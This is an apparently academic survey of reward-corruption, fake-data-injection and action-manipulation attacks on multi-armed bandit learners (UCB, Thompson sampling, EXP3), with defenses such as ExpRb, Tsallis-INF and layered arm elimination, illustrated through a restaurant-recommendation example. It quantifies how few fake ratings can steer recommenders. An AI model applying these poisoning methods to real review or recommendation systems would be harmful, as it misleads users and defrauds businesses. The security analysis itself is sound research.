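Jun and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows the arms' means can steer any learner with logarithmic regret into pulling a target arm in almost every round, using total corruption that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They call this the oracle attack. The attacker alters rewards only when the learner pulls a different arm, and a learner with logarithmic regret rarely pulls arms that look worse.

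For the two restaurants and a million visitors, UCB with a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ sends about $2\ln T/0.1^2$ visitors to A, or roughly 2,760. The attacker changes the feedback by a total of about 553, and the site loses about 99,700 in total reward.

Subtracting less from each reward can require far more corruption in total. If the attacker subtracts only 0.05, A appears to average 0.55 and still looks best, so the site sends it about 989,000 visitors. The attacker subtracts almost 50,000 in total without changing the recommendation. Jun and colleagues show that subtracting the same constant from every non-target arm works only if the constant exceeds the largest amount by which any arm's mean beats the target's.

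Raising the target's rewards also requires a lot of corruption. Adding 0.2 to each of B's scores would make B look best, but a successful attack sends nearly everyone to B, so the attacker would have to add 0.2 almost a million times.

### Attacks on epsilon-greedy and UCB

An attacker rarely knows the arms' means, but it can estimate them because it sees each reward before changing it. In the attacks that Jun and colleagues designed, the attacker waits until the learner pulls a non-target arm, then lowers the reward just enough to bring that arm's reported average below the target's by a safety margin. The margin covers the error in the target's average, so it shrinks as the learner pulls the target more. Against UCB, the attacker adds a constant to the margin to outweigh the exploration bonus.

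They simulated both attacks on two arms with normally distributed rewards, with the inferior arm as the target. For epsilon-greedy, the better arm's mean was higher by 0.1, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner explored with probability 1/t in round t. In 10,000 rounds, the learner pulled the target 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without the attack. In each case, the six pulls of the less-used arm were mostly exploration, because a probability of 1/t produces only about ten exploratory rounds in 10,000, and about half of them land on whichever arm the learner rates lower.

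In UCB runs of ten million rounds, the learner pulled the target arm 156 times without an attack and in all but 2 rounds with one. The attacker doesn't alter the reward from any arm's first pull, so it could have altered the reward in at most one of those 2 rounds.

Each time epsilon-greedy explores, the attacker has to offset the new reward by roughly the gap in mean reward, so the total corruption grows steadily with log T. Against UCB, the attacker applies most of the corruption near the beginning.

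The safety margin explains why the first changes are so large. With two arms, noise of 0.1 and the 5% failure probability used in the UCB simulations, the margin is 0.62 when the learner has pulled the target once and 0.04 after a thousand pulls. An early attack lowers the other arm's average by far more than the real gap, and the attacker then has little to do until UCB's slowly growing bonus makes up the difference.

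### Fewer and larger changes

The same effect suggests a cheaper attack. Making A look worse by g costs 0.1 + g per visit, but the number of visits falls as $2\ln T/g^2$. Doubling g less than doubles the price of each visit and cuts the number of visits to a quarter. These are the figures for UCB and a million visitors:

| A's reported average | Subtracted from each score | Visits to A | Total change |
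|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2,764 | 553 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 308 | 123 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 111 | 67 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 13 | 21 |
| −4.76 | 5.36 | 1 | 5.4 |

In the last row, a single false score keeps the learner away from A for the whole million rounds. That score has to outweigh a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln T}$, so the total change the attacker makes to the scores grows like $\sqrt{\log T}$ instead of $\log T$. Jun and colleagues had noticed that this works if the attacker knows $T$ in advance, and left open whether it works otherwise.

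*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) describes an attack that starts with a moderately large change to the feedback and pushes a non-target arm's reported average further below the target's each time that arm is pulled. The gap grows exponentially, and after n pulls it is at least $3\sigma e^n$, where σ is the noise level. UCB's bonus is at most $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t}$, so it cannot close the gap once n reaches about $\tfrac12\log\log t$, which is 2 pulls, after rounding up, for a million rounds. A similar attack works on Thompson sampling, because an arm with an extremely low average almost never has the highest random draw.

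In simulations of a million rounds, with a gap of 1 and noise of 1, Zuo found that steering UCB required total corruption of 15.9 on average, compared with 241.7 for the attack by Jun and colleagues. Steering Thompson sampling required 19.7. The learner never pulled the non-target arm more than twice.

Zuo also proves that steering UCB or Thompson sampling takes total corruption of at least order $\sqrt{\log T}$, which leaves little room for a smaller attack. Epsilon-greedy with exploration falling as 1/t takes at least order $\log T$, because it explores regardless of the average rewards and no single false reward can stop it. Thompson sampling randomises its choices, yet it takes about as little corruption to steer as UCB. This counts against a suggestion in an earlier version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), that UCB might be easier to exploit than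 algorithms that randomise.

### Attacking an unknown algorithm

Jun and colleagues' practical attacks, like Zuo's, are built for particular algorithms. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed that requirement. Their attacker keeps a running estimate of how far each arm's mean exceeds the target's, adds the margins of error of both averages, and subtracts the total whenever the learner pulls that arm. With high probability the subtraction is always large enough, so the target looks best and the steering argument applies. The attacker needs to know neither the means nor the algorithm. (It does need to know how noisy the rewards are.)

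Liu and Shroff prove that this attack steers any learner with logarithmic regret, and that the total change it makes to the rewards also grows only logarithmically. Choosing a different algorithm, or keeping the choice secret, therefore doesn't protect a learner that does well on honest rewards. Secrecy does force the attacker to alter the rewards more in some cases. In their simulations, the general attack changed the rewards slightly more than Jun and colleagues' specialised attack on epsilon-greedy, and much more than the one on UCB.

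Ma and Zhou (2023) prove in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* that an attacker can also steer algorithms designed for adversarial rewards, such as EXP3. The attack works on any such algorithm with sublinear regret, and the total change it makes to the feedback grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

### Changing the action and leaving the reward alone

Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, consider an attacker who alters the learner's action instead of the reward. Suppose a third restaurant, C, averages 0.3. When the site sends a visitor to A, the attacker redirects the visitor to C, and the site records C's score under A's name. A then appears to average 0.3, and the steering argument applies unchanged. Over a million rounds, UCB tries A about $2\ln T/0.2^2 \approx 690$ times, so the attacker has to redirect about 690 visitors.

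Every score in this attack is genuine, so a filter for implausible ratings would not detect it. But the attacker can only pass off one existing arm as another, so it needs an arm that is worse than the target. If B were the worst restaurant in town, no substitution could make A look worse than B.

### How realistic the attacker is

Liu and Shroff's result answers the objection that a real attacker wouldn't know the means or the algorithm. It is harder to defend the assumptions that the attacker can change a reward by any amount and can intercept every reward.

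The attacks that change rewards least in total depend most on being able to change a single reward by any amount. In Zuo's simulation, the attacker changed rewards by a total of 15.9 over at most two pulls, so it must have moved at least one reward by about eight times the noise level. A review site, for example, would not accept such an extreme score. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, the attacks in the last two rows of the table are impossible, and the total change the attacker needs again grows like log T. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis.

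They defend continuous access by noting that large industrial systems use separate components to choose the arm, collect the reward and update the algorithm. An intruder could alter rewards in transit between them. This is plausible for someone who has broken into the system, but a rival restaurant has no such access. Liu and Shroff study a somewhat less demanding intrusion, in which a news site collects clicks during the day and updates its algorithm at night, and the attacker edits the stored data just before the update. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 stored rewards, every attack succeeded, meaning only that the algorithm would very probably pull the target arm in the next round. The changes amounted to less than 10% of the data's magnitude for epsilon-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

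Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, argue that the standard model overstates what real attackers can do in some ways and understates it in others. Nobody can overwrite the ratings of thousands of real diners, but someone with fake accounts can review any restaurant at any time, including one the site has not just recommended. In their model, the attacker can therefore add records but cannot change or delete any, and each fake reward must lie in the valid range.

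This attack waits until the learner has pulled a non-target arm a number of times proportional to log T. It then adds enough fake records with the lowest possible score to bring that arm's average below a cautious estimate of the target's. With the fakes included, the arm has so many records that its bonus stays small until the end. The attack uses on the order of log T fakes per arm, provided that the lowest possible score is far enough below the target's mean.

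The restaurants show why an attacker should act early. To hide A from UCB for the rest of a million rounds, the attacker has to bring A's index below 0.5 with fake zeros:

| Honest visits to A so far | Fake zeros needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 135 |
| 100 | 203 |
| 1,000 | 624 |
| 10,000 | about 3,200 |

The site sends most of its visitors to the best restaurant, so honest scores accumulate quickly there, and the attacker has to outweigh all of those scores.

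Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on UCB with ten films from the MovieLens ratings data, targeting the least popular. Over a million rounds, the learner chose the target 99.68% of the time, compared with 0.02% when they added the same fake ratings at random times. A sudden burst of bad reviews might attract attention, so they also tried batches of at most ten per film with a waiting period between batches, which worked just as well. The attacker chooses each waiting period so that the next batch arrives before the learner returns to the film.

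The paper notes that its analysis assumes honest feedback on an arm arrives only when the learner pulls it. But diners also find restaurants for themselves and review them. If these reviews of A keep arriving at a steady rate, they dilute the fakes, and the attacker may need a number of fakes proportional to T.

*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) considers a more restricted attacker, who can add fake records only to the historical data that a learner starts from and has no access after deployment. If the target's mean is well above the lowest possible reward, an attack on UCB still needs only order K log T fake records, such as a few bad reviews for each competitor.

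A target close to the minimum is much harder to promote. No fake score can put a competitor below a restaurant that already gets nothing but zeros, so the attacker has to praise the target as well. That praise wears off, because the learner goes on to collect about T honest zeros from the target. Keeping the target's average at ρ to the end takes about ρT fake scores of 1. Hiding the competitors takes a number of zeros proportional to $K\log T/\rho^2$, because their bonuses have to stay below ρ. The total has the form

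$$a\rho + \frac{b}{\rho^2},$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $a\rho = 2b/\rho^2$. The cheapest attack therefore spends two thirds of its fakes on promoting the target and one third on running down the competitors. The total is of order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$, and Zeng, Poon and colleagues prove that no attack that makes UCB choose such a target in every round after deployment can do substantially better.

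This fits what dishonest sellers do. Research has found Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunding purchases in return for five-star reviews.

One test of the attack set *Glitter*, a film with 11 positive ratings out of 669, against nine popular films. In every repetition, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after deployment. When an attacker instead intervened throughout, reducing the other films' ratings to the minimum whenever UCB chose them, UCB still picked those films nearly half the time over a million rounds.

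The share of ratings the attacker must fake shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, but it is large in practice. With ten films, a million rounds and the experiment's noise setting, their formula gives about 124,000 fake ratings, or one record in eight, for a target at the very bottom of the scale. A site would have a fair chance of noticing that many, but the learners in both papers accept every record they receive, so the experiments don't measure how well filtering or auditing would work.

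## Randomised learners and the weight put on rare observations

A few false rewards can mislead UCB and Thompson sampling because both rely on averages. EXP3 instead estimates each arm's total reward, and it might choose any arm in any round. An adversary who must act before EXP3 draws an arm can do little harm, but one who acts after the draw can do much more, because EXP3 multiplies the reward of a rarely chosen arm by a large number.

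### The EXP3 update

Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (2020), set out EXP3 as follows. Every arm a starts with a weight $w_a = 1$. In each round:

1. The learner computes a probability for each arm,
$$p_a = (1-\gamma)\frac{w_a}{\sum_b w_b} + \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$
2. It draws an arm and observes a reward x. Its estimate $\hat x_a$ is $x/p_a$ for the arm it drew and 0 for all the others.
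3. It multiplies each arm's weight by $\exp(\gamma \hat x_a/K)$.

The learner spends a share γ of its rounds on uniform exploration. This keeps every probability at or above γ/K, so no estimate can exceed K/γ. A usual choice of γ is about $\sqrt{K\ln K/T}$, which is 0.0012 for two restaurants and a million visitors. The site then sends each restaurant at least one visitor in 1,700 on average, however bad its scores have been.

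### Changes made before the draw

Suppose a weak adversary adds $c_a$ to arm a's reward, where $c_a$ may be negative. The learner draws the arm with probability $p_a$, so the average value of its estimate is

$$p_a\cdot\frac{x_a + c_a}{p_a} + (1-p_a)\cdot 0 = x_a + c_a.$$

Because the probability cancels, a change of −0.2 lowers the estimate by 0.2 on average, whether the learner picks the arm half the time or once in a thousand rounds. Over the whole game, the adversary can therefore shift an arm's estimated total by at most C on average, while the best arm's uncorrupted lead grows by the gap Δ every round.

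In the three-phase attack on the restaurants, 200 rounds of zeros for both leave their estimated totals level, and another 100 rounds in which only B scores 1 put B ahead by about 100. Once the attack ends, A gains 0.1 per round on B and draws level after 1,000 rounds. Because γ is so small, a lead of 100 raises B's share of the visitors only from 50% to 51.5%. If the estimates stay near their averages, the site loses about 65 points to the attack, compared with about 40,000 under UCB.

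A more general argument applies to any attack made before the draw. As Yang and colleagues point out, the ordinary adversarial setting already covers such attacks. The corrupted rewards are another arbitrary sequence, so EXP3's regret on them is of order $\sqrt{KT\log K}$, and its regret on the true rewards is at most 2C higher. If C is a vanishing share of T, so is the regret, which means EXP3 is not vulnerable to a weak adversary.

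### Changes made after the draw

Now suppose diners can leave only likes and dislikes, scored 1 and 0, and the site currently picks A with probability 0.01. A strong adversary waits until the site sends someone to A and then turns a like into a dislike. That like would have added 1/0.01 = 100 to A's estimated total. Ten such changes use a budget of 10 and lower the total by 1,000. With a gap of 0.1, making up the difference takes 10,000 honest rounds on average. A weak adversary would need a budget of 1,000 to cause the same shift.

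The probability still cancels in the average effect of a strong adversary's changes, but it no longer cancels in the amount of budget they use. Subtracting c every time the learner draws the arm lowers the estimate by c per round on average, but uses c of the budget only in the share $p_a$ of rounds when the learner draws the arm. Each unit of budget therefore moves the estimated total by $1/p_a$. Di and Gu identify this amplification as the main obstacle to handling strong corruption with adversarial bandit algorithms, and their own estimator for linear rewards avoids inverse probabilities. As A's total falls, so does its probability, which gives the next false score a larger weight, up to a maximum of K/γ, about 1,700 here.

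Even so, EXP3 is much more expensive to steer than UCB. Suppose a strong adversary reports 0 whenever the site picks A, while B averages 0.5. EXP3 changes its probabilities slowly, so the site makes about 2,360 visits to A before B takes nearly all the traffic. Uniform exploration adds about 590 more over the million rounds. The adversary has to falsify each of those scores, by 0.6 on average, for a total of about 1,770. These are rough figures for the corruption required to keep the site sending nearly everyone to B for a million rounds:

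| | UCB | EXP3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak adversary (largest change in each round) | 200 | over 50,000 |
| Strong adversary (change to the chosen arm) | 67 | 1,770 |

(A weak adversary who lowers A by 0.05 and raises B by 0.05 in every round uses 50,000 and only makes them tie.)

Against UCB, the weak and strong adversaries both need budgets that grow like log T. Against EXP3, the weak adversary needs a budget proportional to T, while the strong adversary needs one proportional to $\sqrt T$. Since $\sqrt T$ becomes a negligible fraction of T as T grows, EXP3 is vulnerable to a strong adversary.

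### Tsallis-INF

EXP3 has a regret guarantee of order $\sqrt T$ (with a logarithmic factor in K) for both adversarial and honest random rewards. The Tsallis-INF algorithm (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ on any rewards and of order log T on honest random ones. It needs no advance information about the type of rewards, the amount of corruption or the length of the game.

Tsallis-INF can use the same importance-weighted estimates as EXP3 but converts them into probabilities differently. Zimmert and Seldin work with losses, which for rewards between 0 and 1 are simply one minus the reward. If $\hat L_a$ is arm a's estimated total loss, the learner picks the probabilities that maximise

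$$-\sum_a p_a \hat L_a + \frac{4}{\eta_t}\sum_a \sqrt{p_a}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{\sqrt t}.$$

The first term favours arms with low losses. The second, a form of Tsallis entropy, is largest when the probabilities are equal. (Shannon entropy in its place gives EXP3's exponential weights.) The solution is

$$p_a = \frac{4}{\eta_t^2(\hat L_a - z)^2},$$

where z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An arm's probability thus falls with the square of its estimated disadvantage, which is much slower than exponentially.

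After $t$ rounds, an inferior arm's total loss exceeds the best arm's by about $\Delta t$. Substituting this for the bracket gives a probability of about $1/(\Delta^2 t)$ of pulling that arm. For restaurant B, this is 1% in round 10,000 and 0.01% in round 1,000,000. Summing over all $T$ rounds gives about $\log T/\Delta^2$ pulls, and therefore regret of about $\log T/\Delta$, which is the best possible order.

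The estimates are too noisy for this calculation to be a proof. The variance of an arm's estimated total is about the sum of $1/p_a$ over the rounds so far. With these probabilities that comes to about $\Delta^2t^2/2$, so the standard deviation is about 0.7Δt, nearly as large as the difference to be detected. Earlier researchers dealt with the noise by adding exploration, which raised the regret to order $(\log T)^3$, later improved to $(\log T)^2$. Zimmert and Seldin found an argument that uses only the average probability of pulling each arm, and it also covers corruption.

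### The self-bounding argument

Let R be the regret on the corrupted rewards, $a^*$ the best arm, and $p_{t,a}$ the average probability of pulling arm a in round t. The adversary is weak, and C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward. The version below follows *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021), which sets out the steps most plainly.

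**An upper bound.** The analysis of Tsallis-INF gives

$$R \le B\sum_{t}\sum_{a\ne a^*}\sqrt{\frac{p_{t,a}}{t}} + D,$$

where B is a constant (5/4 is enough) and D is of order K log T. The bound is small if the learner rarely pulls arms other than the best one. Even in the worst case the square roots for one round add up to at most $\sqrt{K-1}$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

**A lower bound.** On true rewards, the regret is exactly the sum of the gaps times the pull probabilities. R differs from it by at most 2C, so

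$$R \ge \sum_t\sum_{a\ne a^*}\Delta_a p_{t,a} - 2C.$$

**The combination.** For any λ between 0 and 1, R equals (1 + λ)R − λR. Applying the upper bound to the first term and the lower bound to the second, and using 1 + λ ≤ 2, gives

$$R \le \sum_t\sum_{a\ne a^*}\left(2B\sqrt{\frac{p_{t,a}}{t}} - \lambda\Delta_a p_{t,a}\right) + 2D + 2\lambda C.$$

**The maximum of each bracket.** As a function of $\sqrt{p_{t,a}}$, the bracket is a parabola that opens downwards. Its peak is at $\sqrt{p_{t,a}} = B/(\lambda\Delta_a\sqrt t)$ and its height there is $B^2/(\lambda\Delta_a t)$. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is at most 1 + ln T, so

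$$R \le \frac{B^2}{\lambda}S + 2D + 2\lambda C, \qquad S = \sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{1+\ln T}{\Delta_a}.$$

**The choice of λ.** The learner doesn't use λ, so the proof can set it to whatever makes the bound smallest. If C is small, λ = 1 gives a bound of order S. If C is larger than $B^2S/2$, then $\lambda = B\sqrt{S/(2C)}$ makes the first and last terms equal and gives $2B\sqrt{2CS} + 2D$. With a single inferior arm, the two cases together come to

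$$R = O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{\Delta} + \sqrt{\frac{C\log T}{\Delta}}\right).$$

The argument works because pulling inferior arms raises the lower bound on regret in proportion to p, but the upper bound only in proportion to $\sqrt p$. If the learner pulled these arms too often, the lower bound would exceed the upper one. With C = 0, setting $\Delta p$ equal to $B\sqrt{p/t}$ gives $p = B^2/(\Delta^2t)$, which is the earlier rough rate with a constant factor.

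### What the Tsallis-INF bound covers

R is the regret on corrupted rewards. The regret on true rewards can be up to 2C higher, so the square root of C in the bound is consistent with the swapping example, where every learner can lose at least C. The bound covers only average regret, and this restriction is hard to avoid. Zimmert and Seldin cite a proof by Auer and Chiang that no algorithm can combine the best average regret on random rewards with the best high-probability guarantee on adversarial ones.

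The proof needs a unique best arm before corruption. If two restaurants tied for best, one of them would stay in the sum with a gap of zero, and its bracket would lose the negative term that keeps it small. Zimmert and Seldin conjecture that only the proof needs this assumption. They simulated one inferior arm with increasing numbers of tied best arms, running each setting 1,000 times, and the extra best arms did not increase the regret.

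The distributions of the uncorrupted rewards can change over time, provided that the gaps between the arms stay fixed. In another simulation, the average losses of all the arms rose and fell together in phases of increasing length, but the best arm kept the same advantage. UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while EXP3 and Tsallis-INF were nearly unaffected.

Masoudian and Seldin later tightened the bound for large C. In the step that maximises the brackets, the original proof treats each arm separately and ignores the fact that the probabilities in a round can't add up to more than 1. Keeping that constraint, and choosing λ and the probabilities jointly, replaces $\log T$ in the corruption term with

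$$\log\frac{(K-1)T}{2C\sum_{a\neq a^*} 1/\Delta_a}.$$

For the two restaurants, with a million visitors and C = 5,000, the logarithm drops from 13.8 to 2.3, though constants in the full bound offset much of that gain. The refinement also helps conceptually, because the same formula now gives the $\sqrt{KT}$ bound for arbitrary rewards in the limit as C grows.

None of this protects Tsallis-INF from a strong adversary. If C counts only changes to the chosen arm, the best arm's total over all rounds can change by far more than C, and the lower bound fails. When the uncorrupted rewards are random, an attacker needs less corruption to steer Tsallis-INF than to steer EXP3. An attacker who always reports 0 for A creates an ordinary random problem with a gap of 0.5, in which Tsallis-INF visits A only about log T times, compared with about $\sqrt T$ for EXP3.

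### Learners that don't know about the attacker

Yang and colleagues studied a strong adversary in the adversarial setting. The environment fixes all the rewards before the game starts. After each draw, an attacker alters the chosen arm's reward, and only these changes count against the attacker's budget. In their example, a network learns which route carries data fastest. An attacker can detect which route the network is using and flood it with dummy traffic so that the route appears slow.

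Yang and colleagues' first result applies to any learner, including EXP3, that guarantees regret of order $\sqrt T$ on every two-armed problem and does not account for the attack. For any ε between 0 and 1/8, some attacker with a budget of order $T^{1/2+2\varepsilon}$ can force regret of order $T^{1-\varepsilon}$ with high probability. A budget slightly above $\sqrt T$ is therefore enough to make regret nearly proportional to T. The result also holds for random rewards, which they use in the proof.

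Two towns show why such an attack works. In the first, restaurant A honestly averages 0.4 and B averages 0.5. In the second, A averages 0.6, but an attacker subtracts 0.2 whenever the site picks A. The site sees the same scores in both towns, so it behaves the same way in both. If it visits A n times, it loses 0.1n in the first town and 0.1(T − n) in the second, where the attacker spends 0.2n. A guarantee of $\sqrt T$ regret in the first town limits n to $10\sqrt T$, and a budget of $2\sqrt T$ is then enough to ruin the second. (This is a calculation about averages, while the theorem covers nearly every run.)

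The theorem shows that a learner can't have both low regret in the honest town and protection against an attacker of unknown strength. This is narrower than Yang and colleagues' summary, which says that every algorithm unaware of the attack fails. A learner could visit A more often, so that the attacker would need a larger budget, but its regret in the honest town would then exceed $\sqrt T$.

In the reviews on NeurIPS's page for *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (2020), one reviewer says the proof of this theorem may be incomplete but is fixable. The possible gap concerns learners that pull the inferior arm about T/ln T times, and the reviewer closes it with a comparison much like the one between the two towns. The reviews also give the paper's lower bound for learners that do know the budget: on some problem, any such learner has regret of at least order $\sqrt T + C$.

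### A bonus for rarely chosen arms

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, ExpRb, comes close to that lower bound. It changes only EXP3's estimate. When the learner draws an arm with probability p and observes a possibly false reward x, it records

$$\hat x = \frac{x + \delta}{p},$$

where δ is a bonus between 0 and 1 that makes up for what an attacker may have taken away. The learner also keeps a record q of the lowest probability at which it has drawn this arm, starting from q = 1. If p is at least q, there is no bonus. If p is lower, the bonus is

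$$\delta = G\left(1 - \frac pq\right),$$

and q then drops to p. The learner sets the parameter G to the attacker's budget. (The algorithm caps δ at 1, since no attacker can take more than 1 from a single reward, and then lowers q by less.)

After division by p, the bonus adds $G(1/p - 1/q)$ to the arm's estimated total. Each bonus starts from the previous record, so the intermediate terms cancel and the bonuses together add $G(1/q - 1)$, where q is now the lowest probability at which the learner has drawn the arm. An attacker who corrupts the arm's feedback by a total of C therefore can't lower its estimated total by more than C/q. With G = C, the net reduction is at most C, as it would be for a weak adversary.

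In the earlier example, a budget of 10 lowered A's total by 1,000 when A's probability was 0.01. If that probability has fallen gradually from 1 and G is 10, the bonuses add 10 × (100 − 1) = 990.

The bonuses also make the arms look better than they are, but not by much. Since 1 − p/q is never more than ln(q/p), the values of δ for one arm add up to at most G ln(1/q), or 46 in the example. No probability falls below γ/K, so over K arms the total is at most GK ln(K/γ). Yang and colleagues prove that ExpRb has regret of order

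$$\sqrt{KT\log K} + KC\log T.$$

An attacker could also raise an inferior arm's reward when the learner rarely draws it, and the weight 1/p would amplify that change too. ExpRb needs no correction for this. EXP3's guarantee compares the rewards the learner observes with the best arm's estimated total, so the danger is that the best arm's estimate is too low. Raising the other arms' rewards inflates the observed rewards by at most C in total.

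Yang and colleagues define regret as the best arm's total true reward minus the altered rewards the learner receives. Using the learner's true rewards instead changes the regret by at most C, which doesn't affect its order.

The main practical weakness, which one reviewer also raises, is that the learner must know the attacker's budget or an upper bound on it. If G is too small, the proof no longer guarantees that the best arm is protected. If G is too large, the learner performs worse because it guards against corruption that never happens. Yang and colleagues left open whether a learner could manage knowing only that an attacker exists, not its budget. They reported no experiments.

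### Attacks on adversarial bandit algorithms

Only a few researchers have studied how to attack these algorithms. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) notes that its attack, designed for learners that see information about each user before choosing, would also fool EXP3. The most detailed study is still Ma and Zhou's *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*. In its review of earlier work, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (May 2026) says most attacks on bandits target stationary random rewards, and cites only Ma and Zhou for the adversarial setting.

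Their attacker fixes in advance a rule for the rewards it will report for each arm, and the steering argument then applies with a regret guarantee of order $\sqrt T$ instead of a logarithmic one. If the target arm always gives a reward of at least ρ, the attacker reports 0 for every other arm. EXP3 then pulls the other arms at most about $\sqrt T/\rho$ times, and the same bound holds for the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards.

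A target that sometimes pays 0 needs help. Suppose the attacker raises the target's reward to some small floor f whenever it would otherwise be lower. This costs up to fT, while the other arms receive about $\sqrt T/f$ pulls, each costing at most 1. The total,

$$fT + \frac{\sqrt T}{f},$$

is smallest at $f = T^{-1/4}$, where it is of order $T^{3/4}$. Ma and Zhou use a floor of $t^{-1/4}$ that shrinks over time and get the same order. They prove that no attack can do better if it has to work without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. The attacker does need to know how fast the learner's regret grows, and the slower that growth, the cheaper the attack.

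Ma and Zhou found in experiments that their attacks worked on both EXP3 and ExpRb. This doesn't contradict ExpRb's guarantee, which limits regret rather than the number of times the learner pulls a particular arm. If two products get equally many clicks, a seller can make the learner recommend one of them every time without causing any regret. If the worse product gets only $1/\sqrt T$ fewer clicks per round on average, recommending it in all $T$ rounds adds $\sqrt T$ regret, which is also within the guarantee.

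### What EXP3 gives up on honest rewards

When nobody corrupts the scores, EXP3 loses more than UCB because it adjusts more slowly. With γ set for a million visitors, EXP3 splits the site's traffic almost evenly at first and shifts it towards A over tens of thousands of rounds. It loses about 1,180 points while it learns and about 60 more through uniform exploration, compared with about 280 for UCB. For a hundred million visitors, EXP3 loses about 12,400 points and UCB about 370, since EXP3's regret grows with $\sqrt T$ and UCB's with log T.

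Part of this loss comes from fixing γ in advance for the worst case. Versions of EXP3 that adjust to the data, or that are given the gaps, have regret of order $(\log T)^2$ on random rewards, and Zimmert and Seldin report that nobody knew whether that rate could be improved. In their simulations of up to ten million rounds with uncorrupted random rewards, EXP3 with a learning rate that shrinks over time did about as well as UCB. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, and Tsallis-INF with a less noisy importance-weighted estimate had only slightly more.

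## Algorithms built to tolerate corruption, and their limits

Arm elimination loses little when rewards are uncorrupted, but a short run of false rewards can make it lose heavily. EXP3 tolerates such a run if the adversary is weak, but it loses more than arm elimination when rewards are uncorrupted. Most attempts to combine the strengths of both start from arm elimination and fix its weaknesses one at a time.

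### Wider margins of error

An attacker who changes rewards by a total of at most C can shift the average of n rewards by at most C/n. A learner that knows C can therefore add C/n to its margin of error, as Lykouris and colleagues propose. Keeping the earlier simplified constants, the margin after n pulls becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}} + \frac{C}{n}.$$

The ordinary margin covers only chance errors, which is why 56 pulls of each restaurant were enough for the site to drop A when an attacker reported 0 for A and 1 for B. That attack changes A's scores by 0.6 on average and B's by 0.5, or about 62 in total. (Arm elimination is deterministic, so the attacker knows which restaurant comes next and changes only that score.)

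Now suppose the site sets C to 100 and the attacker spends all of it. The false scores run out after 91 pulls of each restaurant. B's average is then ahead by 1, but each margin is about 1.5, and the site drops a restaurant only if the difference exceeds the sum of the two. A survives, and honest scores gradually outweigh the false ones. These are the points the site loses over a million visitors:

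| | No attack | Attack with a budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary margins | 550 | almost 100,000 |
| Margins widened for C = 100 | 910 | 1,070 |

In general, the site can drop B once both parts of the margin are small compared with the gap Δ. The first part requires about $\log T/\Delta^2$ pulls and the second about $C/\Delta$. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the total is of order $\log T/\Delta + C$. With K arms, each inferior arm can add an extra C, for a total of order KC. Lykouris and colleagues first proved a looser bound, with C/Δ in place of C, and remarked that the factor of 1/Δ could be removed. Wang and colleagues later proved the tighter bound.

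The learner loses points to this protection whether or not anyone attacks. A site that sets C to 10,000 loses about 23,600 points even if every score is honest. A site that sets C too low can still lose everything. For example, if the margins are widened for a budget of 100, an attacker who spends 370 can make the site drop A after 336 pulls of each restaurant.

### Restarting from scratch

Gupta and colleagues describe a simpler repair for attacks that can corrupt only the first C rounds, where C is unknown to the learner. The learner runs ordinary arm elimination but discards all its data and restarts at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its regret is then of order $C + \sum 1/\Delta$, up to logarithmic factors, where the sum runs over the inferior arms.

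Restarting defeats the attack on the two restaurants, because the attack ends at round 112 and the site discards the false scores at round 128. But the site has to reject B again after each later restart, so it loses about 4,100 points over the million visitors, several times more than it would without restarts.

But an attacker who waits can repeat the burst just after the last restart, at round 524,288. The site then drops A for the remaining 475,000 or so visitors and loses about 47,500 points. To withstand corruption at any time, an algorithm has to keep some source of information that the burst barely affects.

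### Layers that see only part of the corruption

Lykouris and colleagues get such a source by sampling. Their simplest version runs two copies of arm elimination and still assumes that C is known. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. Each copy keeps its own averages.

A weak adversary has to commit to its changes before the learner picks a copy, so the slow copy receives about 1/C of the corruption, or 1 unit on average. With probability at least 1 − δ it receives no more than ln(1/δ) + 3, which slightly wider margins can absorb. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too.

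If the attacker tricks the fast copy into dropping A, the site sends nearly everyone to B until the slow copy, which sees almost uncorrupted scores, drops B. The fast copy then has no arms left, so the site plays the arm the slow copy still keeps, which is A. When the scores are uncorrupted, the fast copy drops B quickly, and the slow copy adds a similar amount of regret.

Recovery takes C times as long as the slow copy would need alone. With a budget of C = 100 and a million visitors, the slow copy needs about 6,600 pulls of each restaurant. It chooses only once in 100 rounds, so it would finish after 1.3 million rounds, too late to help. With a hundred million visitors, it finishes after about 1.8 million rounds, and the site loses about 175,000 points instead of ten million.

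To handle an unknown C, Lykouris and colleagues run about log T layers and choose layer ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. A layer that drops an arm also drops it from every faster layer. Whatever the budget turns out to be, some layer is slow enough to see only a little corruption. For a budget of 100 it is the seventh, which runs once in 128 rounds. The average regret is of order

$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{KC+\log T}{\Delta_a}\log(KT).$$

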